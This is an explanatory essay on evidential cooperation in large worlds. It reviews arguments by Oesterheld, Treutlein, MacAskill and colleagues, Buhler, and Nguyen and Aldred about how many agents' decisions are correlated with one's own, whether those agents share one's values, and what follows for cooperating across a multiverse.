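In all of these examples, you can decide without knowing exactly how many others reason as you do. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which the exact number matters. Twenty people receive a letter offering a billion dollars each to those who reply, but only if exactly five do. If all twenty reason alike, nobody wins if they all reply or all stay silent. They do best if each replies with probability 5/20, which gives about a 20% chance that exactly five reply. With forty players, the best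 probability would be 5/40. The same difficulty arises for any task that only a few agents in the multiverse need to carry out, such as finding that one proof.

### Beliefs about types of agent

Nobody knows how many agents in the multiverse hold each set of values. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses agents' beliefs in place of these numbers. Each agent has a type, which consists of her values and circumstances. An agent of type t assigns probability p(t′ | t) to any other agent being of type t′. This probability is conditional on her own type because her type is evidence about what other agents are like.

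If utilities add up, the expected utility of an agent of type t in a set of n agents is what she produces for her own values, plus (n − 1) times the sum, over all types t′, of p(t′ | t) multiplied by what an agent of type t′ produces for type t. When n is large, the first term is negligible. The factor n − 1 then cancels when she compares two policies, and only her beliefs about types remain.

With two types, let q be your probability that another agent is of the other type. A compromise benefits you if

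q × G > (1 − q) × L,

where G is what you gain when an agent of the other type compromises and L is what you lose when one of your own type does. If you are certain that everyone is of your type, q is zero and there is nobody to trade with. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to you can also go into these probabilities. In the third example, if each agent counts in proportion to her d, the other type makes up one part in 101. So q is about 0.01, and G must again be about 100 times L.

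Both sides have to gain. If the members of each type think that most other agents are of their own type, both expect less from a compromise. Treutlein studies how fast the gains shrink in a toy model in which agents of two types have equal resources and can spend them on either type's values. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the resources spent, and that everyone gives a share x to the other type's values. You then expect (1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x from each other agent. This is greatest when x = q² / ((1 − q)² + q²), which gives the following results:

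| Belief in the other type (q) | Share given to its values | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

For small q, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of q. When q is low, you expect fewer agents to be of the other type, and each of them gives less to your values. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". Its size depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, where extra spending on your own values soon achieves very little, the gains are larger and fall more slowly. So a small share of potential partners could still make ECL worthwhile, but only if agents give up little by spending resources on one another's goals.

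### Choosing a compromise

This kind of trade doesn't arise in standard game theory. If utilities are additive and each player takes the others' actions as fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium, everyone serves only her own values. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each player's action has the highest expected utility conditional on her taking it.

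In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if the players believe their choices will match, and mutual defection is one if they believe their choices are independent. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players and makes none worse off is a dependency equilibrium. This makes many compromises possible in principle, but it doesn't determine which compromise agents should expect. It also assumes correlated beliefs without explaining why distant agents would have them.

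Treutlein treats ECL as a bargaining problem to choose among the possible compromises, although the cooperators don't actually bargain. Oesterheld had proposed that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Treutlein shows that they must do so to reach an outcome where no one can gain without someone else losing, but choosing the weights is hard.

One simple compromise is to rescale each agent's utility function to run from 0 to 1 and add them up. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire would then devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join. Treutlein raises the same objection to other ways of rescaling. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without a compromise. It follows from a few plausible axioms, so agents who cannot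 communicate might still expect one another to settle on it. But since the agents do not negotiate, it is unclear what would count as the outcome without a compromise.

Even in a perfectly correlated set, some members might do better by compromising only among themselves. Treutlein proves that if utilities are additive, at least one compromise is stable against such breakaway groups, provided the groups expect the worst response outsiders could make while still efficiently pursuing the outsiders' own interests. If outsiders would instead go back to serving only their own values, there may be no stable compromise, because cooperation between two parties can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The set of agents who cooperate could therefore be smaller than the correlated set.

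### Negative correlation

So far d has been positive or zero. If it were negative for some agents, your cooperation would make theirs less likely, and a large set might contain enough of them to cancel out the rest.

Oesterheld thinks widespread negative correlation between agents' decisions is unlikely. Suppose you believe that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about ECL cooperate, and you then learn that a randomly chosen one of them cooperates. You would presumably raise your estimate slightly. If that agent were negatively correlated with the others, you would have to lower it. A few eccentrics may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld sees no reason why evolution would make them common.

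Oesterheld argues that an agent would gain nothing by deliberately making herself negatively correlated with the others so that they cooperate when she defects. If they start out uncorrelated with her, she can simply defect. If they are positively correlated with her, her decision to change herself is evidence that they are changing themselves too. She also can't adopt a rule of doing the opposite of everyone else and then defect regardless, because the rule would no longer determine her choice. He compares this to committing to write down the 100th digit of π and then writing 6 in the hope of making that digit a 6.

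There is also a mathematical limit on negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. So three agents cannot all be opposites of one another, though they can all be alike. Oesterheld states a general version in terms of covariance. Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The covariance of two agents' decisions is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it has the same sign as d. Among n agents, the average covariance between pairs cannot be lower than

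−1 / (4(n − 1)).

He doesn't give the proof, but it is short. The variance of one agent's decision is at most 1/4. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the n individual variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Since a variance cannot be negative, the covariances must add up to at least −n/4. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives the bound.

For a billion agents, the average covariance can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall much below zero. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's cooperating can therefore lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, but can raise it by as much as n − 1 in a set of n agents. Oesterheld takes this as a tentative reason to act as if positive correlations dominate, since your choice would matter far more if they did. He adds that the argument depends on how you spread your credence over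 the possible covariances, and may not work at all.

The bound applies only to averages, and you might not be average. One agent could always do the opposite of a billion agents who all decide alike, so his cooperating would be evidence that they all defect. The bound also permits a case in which ECL would fail. In this case, there are two equally large groups with different values, and each agent always does the same as its own group and the opposite of the other. The number of cooperators never varies, so the average covariance is exactly at the lower limit. Yet your cooperating would show that every agent with different values was defecting. Nothing suggests that the multiverse is like this, but the mathematics alone does not exclude it. The reason to dismiss the case is Oesterheld's argument about what you would infer from one agent's cooperation.

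### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who thinks CDT is probably right may still have reason to care how many correlated agents there are. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is correct should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she is much more confident in CDT.

In their main example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that you would take only B. Otherwise, it is empty. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only B. According to EDT, taking only B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives.

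Suppose you have 99% confidence in CDT and 1% in EDT, and you weight the stakes under each theory by your confidence in it. The case for taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives and the case for taking only B is worth 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, so you take both. Now add other agents who face the same kind of problem, each of whom is 1% more likely to take only B if you do. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because you cannot affect what these agents do, but each agent adds a hundredth of the original 8.8 lives to the stakes under EDT. Those stakes have to grow by a factor of 11.25 to change your decision, which requires 1,025 such agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, and cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

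The total number of correlated agents matters here for the same reason as in the donation game. You value every life saved, whoever saves it, so each agent's act counts in full. If you only wanted a cure for yourself, other agents' boxes would be irrelevant. Correlated agents with opposed values can lower the stakes. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, you choose between boxes of money for charity, while your evil twin faces the same choice with half as much money and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. His choice always matches yours, so he cancels half of the good that EDT attributes to taking one box.

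The wager depends on the claim that you should hedge between decision theories. To support it, MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which box A is visibly empty and box B may contain $1 million. CDT is indifferent between taking B alone and taking both, while EDT strongly favours taking B alone. Even someone with 90% confidence in CDT seems to have every reason to take only B. They also compare two cases with a million lives at stake. Most people would presumably take one box if CDT's only reason to take both were an extra stick of gum, but taking both seems better if the gum is EDT's only reason to take one.

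MacAskill and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. The most serious is that it leads to a regress. If you should hedge because you are unsure which decision theory is right, you should presumably also be unsure whether hedging is right, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. They assume without proof that this problem has a solution.

Another objection is that their way of comparing stakes favours EDT from the start. They use the same values for outcomes under both theories because, they argue, EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. They cite the evil twin as evidence that this method doesn't automatically favour EDT, since the twin lowers the stakes for EDT and leaves those for CDT unchanged.

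A third objection is that agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do might cancel out those who do the same. The reply is that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, and that if the opposites were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes and the stakes for EDT would still be high.

For ECL, the wager makes the total number of agents important again, but only because it determines how much is at stake under EDT. If b_other is 200 times b_u in the third example, with its two groups of a billion agents, cooperating is better by about 100 million b_u under EDT, while under CDT you lose only the single b_u you give up yourself. Someone who weights the theories in this way would cooperate even if she gave EDT a one in ten million chance of being right. But if b_other is only 50 times b_u, EDT and CDT both recommend serving your own values. Enlarging both groups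 equally would never change that, because the ratio of the correlations determines which choice EDT recommends.

### Infinitely many agents

All of these calculations use finite numbers. If the universe is infinite and every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often, then infinitely many exact copies of you face any choice that you face. They save infinitely many lives whether they all take only box B or all take both boxes. In ordinary arithmetic with infinite numbers the two totals are equal, so your choice seems to make no difference.

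MacAskill and colleagues consider a principle from the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan that avoids this result. Under this principle, one world is better than another if it contains more value in every region of space and time around you beyond a certain size. A later version by Frank Arntzenius compares the expected value of actions in the same way. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while the stakes under CDT stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for the wager.

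This principle makes the verdict depend on where people are. Suppose some agents do the opposite of what you do, and people are rearranged so that those whom these agents would save all live closer to you than those whom agents like you would save. Everyone's welfare stays the same, but the principle now favours taking both boxes. That conflicts with the plausible Pareto principle, on which two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people with the same levels of welfare. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that those who keep the Pareto principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds cannot be ranked. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread failures of ranking among infinite worlds will probably hold a view that supports the wager.

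Shares and ratios have the same problem. If infinitely many agents are correlated with you and infinitely many are not, the share who are correlated depends on the order in which you count them, just as you can list the whole numbers so that two odd numbers come before each even one. Counting outwards from your location gives a definite answer if the mix of agents becomes stable over large distances, but an agent elsewhere could ask why you should start there. Treutlein's probabilities have this problem too, even though they concern any one other agent, because there is no way to pick an agent from an infinite list with equal chances for all.

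Oesterheld isn't sure whether correlated decisions make infinite ethics harder or are a step towards solving it. A person's own acts have finite effects, but her choice is linked through all her copies to an infinite amount of value. He expects an eventual solution to preserve most of the conclusions that hold for finite numbers.

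## The case for a very large and varied set

The case for a very large set of correlated agents starts from the claim that weak correlations are enough if there are very many of them. Oesterheld adds that agents can make decisions in similar ways while wanting different things, so the set should be varied as well as large. Nguyen and Aldred argue that correlation fades gradually as agents become less alike. If this is right, your decision to help other value systems is evidence about the decisions of a huge number of agents, most of whom have little in common with you.

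### Weak correlation with very many agents

Oesterheld accepts that few agents anywhere are close copies of you and that many have never heard of superrationality. He therefore supposes that 99.99% of all agents are completely uncorrelated with you on this decision. Suppose the other 0.01% are a billion agents, each of whom is 1% more likely to cooperate if you do. Your cooperating then raises the expected number of other cooperators by

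1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000,000.

He chose these figures to illustrate how little similarity the argument needs, and did not derive them from evidence. Even if the correlation were a million times weaker, or the correlated agents a million times fewer, you could still expect ten more cooperators. A billion may also be a low figure, because it implies a total population of ten trillion, which is over a thousand times Earth's present population but very small for a multiverse.

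Oesterheld's reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging, which used the example of a box of blue balls, relied on the agents' decisions being mostly independent. Suppose each of the billion agents has an independent 1% chance of being linked to you, meaning it will choose whatever you choose. The number of linked agents will then almost certainly be within 20,000 of ten million.

The reply doesn't need full independence, as a simple model (not Oesterheld's) shows. Suppose the billion agents fall into equal groups, each with its own way of reasoning. Each group has an independent 1% chance of being linked to you, and its members are either all linked or all unlinked. The expected number of extra cooperators is ten million however many groups there are, but the chance of getting any at all varies widely:

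| Number of groups | Chance that at least one is linked to you |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

So a few hundred independent groups would be enough. A more serious threat is a doubt that applies to every agent at once, such as whether agents who have never met reason alike about these questions. If your 1% comes mostly from a doubt of that kind, you are in much the same position as the mugger's victim. Oesterheld allows for this, saying his conclusion may not hold for someone sceptical of the underlying assumptions.

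### Similar reasoning, different values

However many agents are correlated with you, ECL would be of little use if they all shared your values, because you might still need to coordinate but would have nothing to trade. Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts are as real as scientific ones, expect every rational agent who looks into morality to discover the same moral facts. If being rational includes using the right decision theory, perhaps everyone who cooperates for superrational reasons will end up with the same values.

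Oesterheld replies that agents can cooperate in this way without having found the correct decision theory, since several rival theories support it. He also sees no sign that people who reject CDT converge on the same values. Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter, but their values differ significantly.

Oesterheld disagrees with Yudkowsky's view that a future missing even a small part of human values could be almost worthless. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values except a dislike of boredom and replays one perfected experience until the end of time. Oesterheld, who cares most about preventing suffering, thinks an endlessly repetitive but happy world would still be far better than one full of suffering, though he admits his own values may be influencing this judgement.

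These examples show that people can agree about decision theory while disagreeing about values. They are weak evidence about how often this happens in the multiverse, because all three are humans living at the same time.

Oesterheld also argues more generally that decision theories are about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. He illustrates this with a donation game for sadists. Omega picks twenty people who enjoy torturing others, care about nothing else, and all reason similarly about such games. Instead of dollars, it gives them hours to spend torturing a slave. If the payoffs are otherwise the same as before, each sadist gets 38 hours if they all send C and 5 hours if they all send D. If their choices are correlated strongly enough, each should send C, and if they all do, total torture rises from 100 hours to 760. Morally, they should all send D, but decision theories as currently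 discussed give them no reason to.

Someone could combine the correct decision theory with the correct moral view and call the result the true theory of rational choice. Oesterheld accepts that this is possible, but a sadist would still achieve her own goals better with an ordinary decision theory. He compares his position to the orthogonality thesis, defended by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, according to which almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

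Oesterheld uses the same point against the view that you are correlated only with near-copies. An agent can follow EDT with any values and many different methods of assigning conditional probabilities. He concludes that decision theories, at least as people now conceive of them, are compatible with a very wide range of minds.

The argument is convincing about values, but the freedom in assigning probabilities also counts against a large set. Two followers of EDT who arrive at their conditional credences by very different methods could disagree about whether ECL works, and then neither one's choice would be much evidence about the other's, even though they share a decision theory.

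Oesterheld also concedes that values and decision procedures, though separable in principle, may be correlated in practice. He thinks it very unlikely that this correlation is strong enough to make ECL much less important, but he offers this as an impression. If he is wrong, the agents most strongly correlated with you will mostly be those that already share your values, and the main objections to a large set start from this possibility.

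### From copies to strangers

Nguyen and Aldred describe a series of agents ranging from an exact copy of you to a random intelligent being. There is no obvious point in the series at which correlation with your decision stops, because each step only adds differences that are a little more likely to affect the decision.

They treat correlation as a property of particular decisions, not of agents. You and your twin might be almost perfectly correlated in a prisoner's dilemma but uncorrelated when choosing lunch. Oesterheld similarly thinks that correlation stays strong as long as the accumulated differences don't affect anyone's reasoning. The order of the series is therefore only a rough guide. An alien who has carefully worked through the argument for ECL might be more correlated with you on this decision than a twin who thinks the argument is silly.

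Under Oesterheld's rule about reasons, cooperating because of the argument for ECL is evidence only about agents who would take that argument seriously. This makes it less clear that the set has no sharp boundary. Nguyen and Aldred accept that you may be able to use only a small fraction of the total correlation, and Oesterheld's figure of 99.99% already excludes almost everyone. But the boundary is still somewhat blurred, because an agent might half accept the argument or reach a similar conclusion through a related one.

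It is also unclear why aliens would think of ECL, but Nguyen and Aldred expect ways of reasoning to converge to some extent. If there is one objectively rational way to reason, agents who reason well should approach it. If there isn't, successful agents should still reason in similar ways, because some ways of reasoning work better than others. Some of these agents would cooperate with a twin, and some of those would discover something like ECL.

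Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that this argument is contested. The version based on success seems especially doubtful, because cooperating with agents you can never meet doesn't make you more successful where you live. Oesterheld himself argues that evolution did not strongly favour superrationality. If successful agents do tend to discover ECL, this is more likely a by-product of their general reasoning ability.

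Agents in different worlds also have different options, none of which is labelled "cooperate". In one of Nguyen and Aldred's examples, a person on Earth writes an essay urging people to be more cooperative, while an agent elsewhere changes an AI system's training to include more diverse views about morality. Each may be promoting the other's values, but it isn't obvious that they are making the same decision.

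Nguyen and Aldred suggest that both face the same abstract choice: whether to commit to acting cooperatively towards other agents who practise ECL. This greatly increases the number of agents who could be correlated with you. However, any decision can be described in many ways, and although a more abstract description fits more agents, one agent's choice may then be weaker evidence of what another will actually do. The suggestion works best if agents think about their decision in these abstract terms before they look at the particular options.

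Even if correlation fades gradually, strangers will dominate the set only if their numbers grow faster than the correlation falls. Suppose, for illustration, that each step along the series adds 1,000 times as many agents but makes the correlation 10 times weaker. Each step then adds 100 times as many expected cooperators as the one before, and almost all of the total comes from strangers. If instead each step adds 10 times as many agents and makes the correlation 1,000 times weaker, almost all of the total comes from near-copies. We can't tell from the series alone which case is closer to the truth. If the many-worlds interpretation is correct, branches that split from yours recently would contain an enormous number of near-copies, which favours the second case.

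### Acting as though the world were large

All of this assumes a world with very many agents. Nguyen and Aldred cite an analysis by Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011) in which the probability that space is exactly flat, and therefore infinite, is 98.6% or 46.2%, depending on the prior assumptions. Aldred considers these results contentious. Many cosmologists start from assumptions that give exact flatness a probability of zero. Since measurements show that space is very nearly flat, those assumptions make it about equally likely that space curves slightly one way and is infinite, or curves slightly the other way and is finite. Nguyen and Aldred disagree about how likely a finite universe is to contain enough agents for ECL.

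Oesterheld also mentions the possibility that the universe is small but repeatedly expands and collapses. Civilisations in different cycles could never interact, but there might be a great many of them.

His figures also illustrate his prudential argument for acting as though the world were large even if you are unsure. If you thought there was only a 1% chance that the world had ten million extra cooperators, the expected number of extra cooperators would still be 100,000.

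The example of the blue balls doesn't help defend this argument, because whether the world is large is a single fact. If you are wrong about it, you lose all the extra cooperators at once. The argument avoids being a Pascal's mugging only if a large world is reasonably likely. Nguyen and Aldred are willing to bet on a large world for this reason, and they think modern cosmology doesn't justify considering it extremely unlikely.

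Nguyen and Aldred also mention an argument that does not depend on cosmology. According to the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, which would very strongly favour a large world. The argument comes from Bostrom's story of the "presumptuous philosopher", which he originally meant as an objection to the assumption. The assumption is controversial, and Nguyen and Aldred note that it causes problems when combined with EDT.

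Other defenders of ECL have also argued from the stakes. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) gives three such arguments that ECL should affect what people do.

With the same figures, the prudential argument can fail for someone who cares about average welfare. The ten million extra cooperators are only one millionth of the population. If each makes one agent better off by some fixed amount, the average rises by a millionth of that amount. In a world of 1,000 agents, none correlated with you, helping one agent by the same amount would raise the average by a thousandth of it, which is 1,000 times as much.

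The argument also seems to fail for people who care only about their own surroundings, since distant cooperators cannot give them anything they want. Someone who wants something to exist at least once, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, may have less influence in a large world because it probably exists there already.

There is also a limit to how large a world the argument can favour. Modal realism, the view that every possible world exists in the same way ours does, would provide more agents than any theory in physics. But Oesterheld points out that everything that could happen would then happen somewhere, whatever anyone did, so no action would seem better than any other. An agent who always bet on the largest possible world would end up betting on one in which her choice made no difference.

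### Who receives the help

Ten million extra cooperators may or may not be enough to justify cooperating, depending on whom they help. Here b_u is again what an agent can produce for her own values and b_other what each recipient gains from her help. If the recipients all have separate goals, Oesterheld's figures give these thresholds:

| Whom each cooperator helps | b_other must exceed |
|---|---|
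| Every correlated agent at once | One ten-millionth of b_u |
| One of the billion correlated agents, picked at random | 100 b_u |
| One of all ten trillion agents, picked at random | 1,000,000 b_u |

Oesterheld wants cooperators to help other superrational agents in particular. This would avoid the last case if the cooperators could work out what those agents value. One act can also benefit many agents if they care about the same things, but then some of the agents correlated with you will share your values, and their cooperation again counts as a loss.

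Nguyen and Aldred include this cost in a model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. The rest have values that are neutral from your point of view. Each agent can produce $1 worth of what she values or $3 worth to be divided equally among all million agents. In the second case, your value system receives three cents, since 1% of the agents hold it. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and every other agent 0.1 percentage points more likely. The expected benefits to your values are:

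| Source | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| You | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0.00 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Cooperating is better, and almost all of the benefit comes from agents with other values. This assumes that their decisions are correlated with yours half as strongly as those of agents who share your values. If they were only a tenth as strongly correlated, their contribution would fall to $5.94 and defecting would be better. At one third as strongly, the two choices are about equally good. As in the earlier example with two groups, a larger population would hardly change this.

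Nguyen and Aldred call the true ratio highly contested and take no joint position on it, though Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. They also suspect that the agents best able to help us may be among those least correlated with us. Superintelligent AI systems with aims unlike ours might have the most power to help, but our choices may be very weak evidence about theirs. Our near-copies on other branches of a many-worlds universe are much more strongly correlated with us but have less power.

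## The case for a small set of like-minded agents

Some people who accept EDT or FDT still doubt that ECL should change what anyone does, either because they think very few agents are correlated with you or because they think the correlated agents mostly share your values. These two claims would weaken the case for ECL in different ways.

### Near-copies with nothing to trade

The simplest objection is that only near-copies are correlated with you, and they share your values. Suppose there are a thousand near-copies of you, and each of you can do 1 unit of good by your shared values or 100 units by someone else's. If you all serve your own values, they gain 1,001 units. If you all help others, your values gain nothing, because the agents you help are uncorrelated with you and will do whatever they would have done anyway. The near-copies multiply the stakes by about a thousand, but the best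 choice is still the one you would have made alone. For this reason, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* treats influence over exact copies as irrelevant to what you should do.

Oesterheld replies that weak correlations with strangers add up and that followers of EDT can have any values. These are good answers to the objection as stated, but they don't rule out a milder version, in which strangers' decisions are correlated with yours but like-minded agents outweigh them.

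To compare the two groups, it helps to follow Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, and give each distant civilisation its own degree of acausal influence. Let S be the total influence you have over agents who share your values, counting yourself as 1, and let D be the total over agents with other values. If their help reaches your values in full, cooperating is better when

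D × b_other > S × b_u.

If few agents are correlated with you, S and D are both small. If the correlated agents mostly share your values, D is small compared with S, as in the earlier example where S was 100 times D. Only the ratio of S to D affects the decision, unless the set is so small that you make up most of S yourself.

The two claims also differ in how much you lose by cooperating if they are true. If hardly anyone is correlated with you, you lose a single b_u. You might accept that risk because you would gain so much if the set turned out to be large. But if many agents are correlated with you and nearly all of them share your values, they give up their b_u too, and your values lose S × b_u. A larger world then increases the loss along with any gain. So you can appeal to the stakes to answer the claim that the set is small, but not the claim that it is like-minded.

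### Buhler's three conditions

Buhler (2022), in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, asks exactly how similar two agents have to be to cooperate for this reason. He calls correlated agents "decision-entangled" and assumes for simplicity that two agents are either entangled on a given decision or not. He also treats entanglement as an objective fact about the agents, an assumption he admits is controversial.

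Two of his characters, John and Arif, both follow EDT, but they disagree about whether their decisions are linked. If John thinks they are and Arif thinks they aren't, John should cooperate and Arif should defect. Their decisions then aren't linked, even though they share a decision theory. So the agents must also be alike in whatever produces their beliefs about the link. Buhler ends up with three conditions:

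1. The agents have compatible decision theories, meaning roughly that both theories allow superrational cooperation or neither does.
2. They form beliefs in linked ways. In the situation they are in, their methods give similar results from similar inputs, and neither agent can change her method unilaterally.
3. They have met compatible evidence, so that these methods lead them to the same belief about whether they are linked.

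In a companion document, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, Buhler works out how confident an agent must be that the link exists. Let α be Alice's probability that she and Bob are linked, and let Γ be her probability that Bob cooperates if they aren't. Then

P(C | C) = α + Γ(1 − α) and P(C | D) = Γ(1 − α).

The difference between them is α, so α equals d. Buhler points out that this makes an uncertain all-or-nothing link equivalent to a certain but partial one.

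In his main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Alice should cooperate if α exceeds one third, whatever Γ is. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the benefits are no longer additive, and α must exceed (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ), which lies between one third and one half. Because this threshold depends on Γ, Alice must also estimate what an unlinked Bob would do.

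Even an α of one third can be hard to reach when it depends on three conditions. If Alice gives the first condition a probability of 70%, and each of the others 70% given the ones before it, α is about 34%, which is barely enough. At 60% each, α is about 22% and she should defect. These percentages are only illustrative, and the example assumes just one other player. ECL could work with a much smaller α if there were enough agents with other values.

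A commenter on Buhler's post questioned the conditions about methods and evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob use completely different methods and evidence but happen to reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share beliefs and a decision theory. If both follow EDT, both will cooperate, so only their beliefs seem to matter. The commenter accepted that in practice agents will usually need similar methods and evidence to reach the same beliefs.

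Buhler replied that the cooperation might be a coincidence. Two agents can't create a link just by believing in one. For example, Alice should cooperate if she believes that she is linked to CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone. But this belief is false, because CooperateBot would still cooperate if she defected, and she would then get more.

The commenter and Buhler seem to be answering different questions. The commenter is right about what Alice should do given her credences, because EDT defines her correlated set by those credences. Buhler is asking when the credences are justified. Anyone who hasn't decided how correlated she is with strangers has to answer Buhler's question first, and she would look for grounds such as similar methods and evidence.

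### Can a CDT agent be correlated with an EDT agent?

Another commenter objected that the condition about decision theories seems to imply that two followers of CDT can be linked, when they both just always defect. Buhler replied that they can be linked. If David follows CDT and plays against a perfect copy of himself, the copy will do whatever he does, even though David ignores this when he decides. But David is very unlikely to be linked to a random follower of CDT, because the two would both defect only by coincidence.

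The commenter also argued that if the link is an objective fact, it shouldn't depend on which decision theory someone holds. Buhler partly agreed, but he thinks the two agents' theories must at least be compatible. Suppose a CDT follower and an EDT follower are told that their decisions are linked. The CDT follower doesn't care and defects, while the EDT follower cooperates. Their decisions differ, so what they were told was wrong.

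Buhler's argument works if both agents are certain to act on their theories. An agent who is certain to defect has a d of zero with everyone. But many agents are less certain. Two people who are still choosing between CDT and EDT may be correlated in which theory they adopt. Someone who gives most of her credence to CDT might still cooperate because of the evidentialist's wager, and then her choice could be correlated with that of a convinced follower of EDT. So the argument removes committed followers of CDT from an EDT agent's set, but not everyone who leans towards CDT.

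### Are all superrational agents correlated?

Even among agents who accept superrationality, opinions about the correlated set range from nearly all of them to a very small fraction.

Some supporters of ECL favour the larger set because superrational agents all have the same task. Each tries to infer what the others want, works out the best compromise, and does what it requires in her own circumstances. Their actions may be quite different, but their goals will be similar to the extent that they inferred one another's values correctly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes a similar ideal, in which every participant follows one compromise that reflects the values of all superrational cooperators.

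A sceptic can say that he accepts superrationality but would defect against someone else who accepts it, because he doesn't believe their decisions are correlated. If he is right about himself, accepting superrationality isn't enough to make two agents' decisions match.

But the sceptic defects only because he already believes the set is small. In Armstrong's terms, the assumption that two agents will decide independently and the assumption that they will decide alike are both self-confirming. The counterexample therefore shows that superrational agents can fail to cooperate, but it is weak evidence about how many are in the sceptic's position.

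A stricter test of membership would also make the set smaller. A comment on the post *Acausal normalcy* describes your ECL partners as the agents you can prove will cooperate if you do. FairBot requires a proof of this general kind. EDT has a much weaker test, which requires only that you think an agent is more likely to cooperate if you do than if you don't.

Practising ECL might itself break the correlation it relies on. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* imagines an agent who is just like you except that you practise ECL and she doesn't. You then need some reason to think that the correlation survives your acting on it. The reply is that ECL doesn't strictly need such recursive reasoning. In principle, you could practise it with a rock if you thought the rock was more likely to fall given one of your choices than another, though that would be a strange thing to believe.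 This reply settles what the definition of ECL requires, but it gives no reason to think you are correlated with agents who have never considered ECL.

### Alice and the agents correlated with her

Buhler applies his conditions to ECL in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he wrote in 2023 and published later. He warns that he stated his views there more strongly than he held them and that he no longer agrees with all of it.

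Buhler's example is Alice, who wants to spend her career reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. After hearing a talk by Oesterheld, she wonders whether to work instead for a compromise between her own values and those of the agents correlated with her. Buhler agrees that this is rational in theory. But it will change what she does only if some of these agents have different values and she can find out what those values are, how common they are among the correlated agents, and how to serve them.

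One way to get this information is to ask what superrational agents in general probably value, and then assume that the ones correlated with Alice are a representative sample. Buhler thinks Oesterheld makes a good case that we have some clues about superrational agents in general. But he rejects the assumption that the sample is representative, because it is true only if the factors that make agents correlated with Alice have little to do with the factors that determine their values.

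We can reconstruct Buhler's argument against it as two premises and a conclusion. First, an agent is much more likely to meet the three conditions if its way of thinking has a common origin with Alice's than if it came to resemble hers independently. Second, agents with this common origin are more likely to share her values. So Alice's correlated agents will tend to share her values more than superrational agents in general do. Buhler supports the first premise with an analogy. If two animals look and behave exactly alike, they probably inherited this from a common ancestor, because convergent evolution rarely produces such a close match. He thinks unrelated agents would converge on all three conditions even more rarely.

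The condition about decision theories does little to narrow the set, since Buhler accepts that agents can reach Alice's theory without sharing her values. The requirement to form beliefs in linked ways narrows it most. How much a new fact changes Alice's mind may depend on her mood and on the status, appearance and voice of the person who tells her. Two versions of Alice who hear the same fact on different days from different people may therefore not end up with linked beliefs. Buhler thinks that even a nearly perfect copy of him might not be linked to him if its surroundings were slightly different. Differences in evidence also matter, but they would matter less if agents weighed evidence more consistently.

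### Whether fragile correlation makes the set like-minded

If correlation is this fragile, the set is smaller but not necessarily more like-minded. Alice's mood has little to do with her values, so it can break her correlation with other people who want to reduce suffering just as easily as with people who want to promote art.

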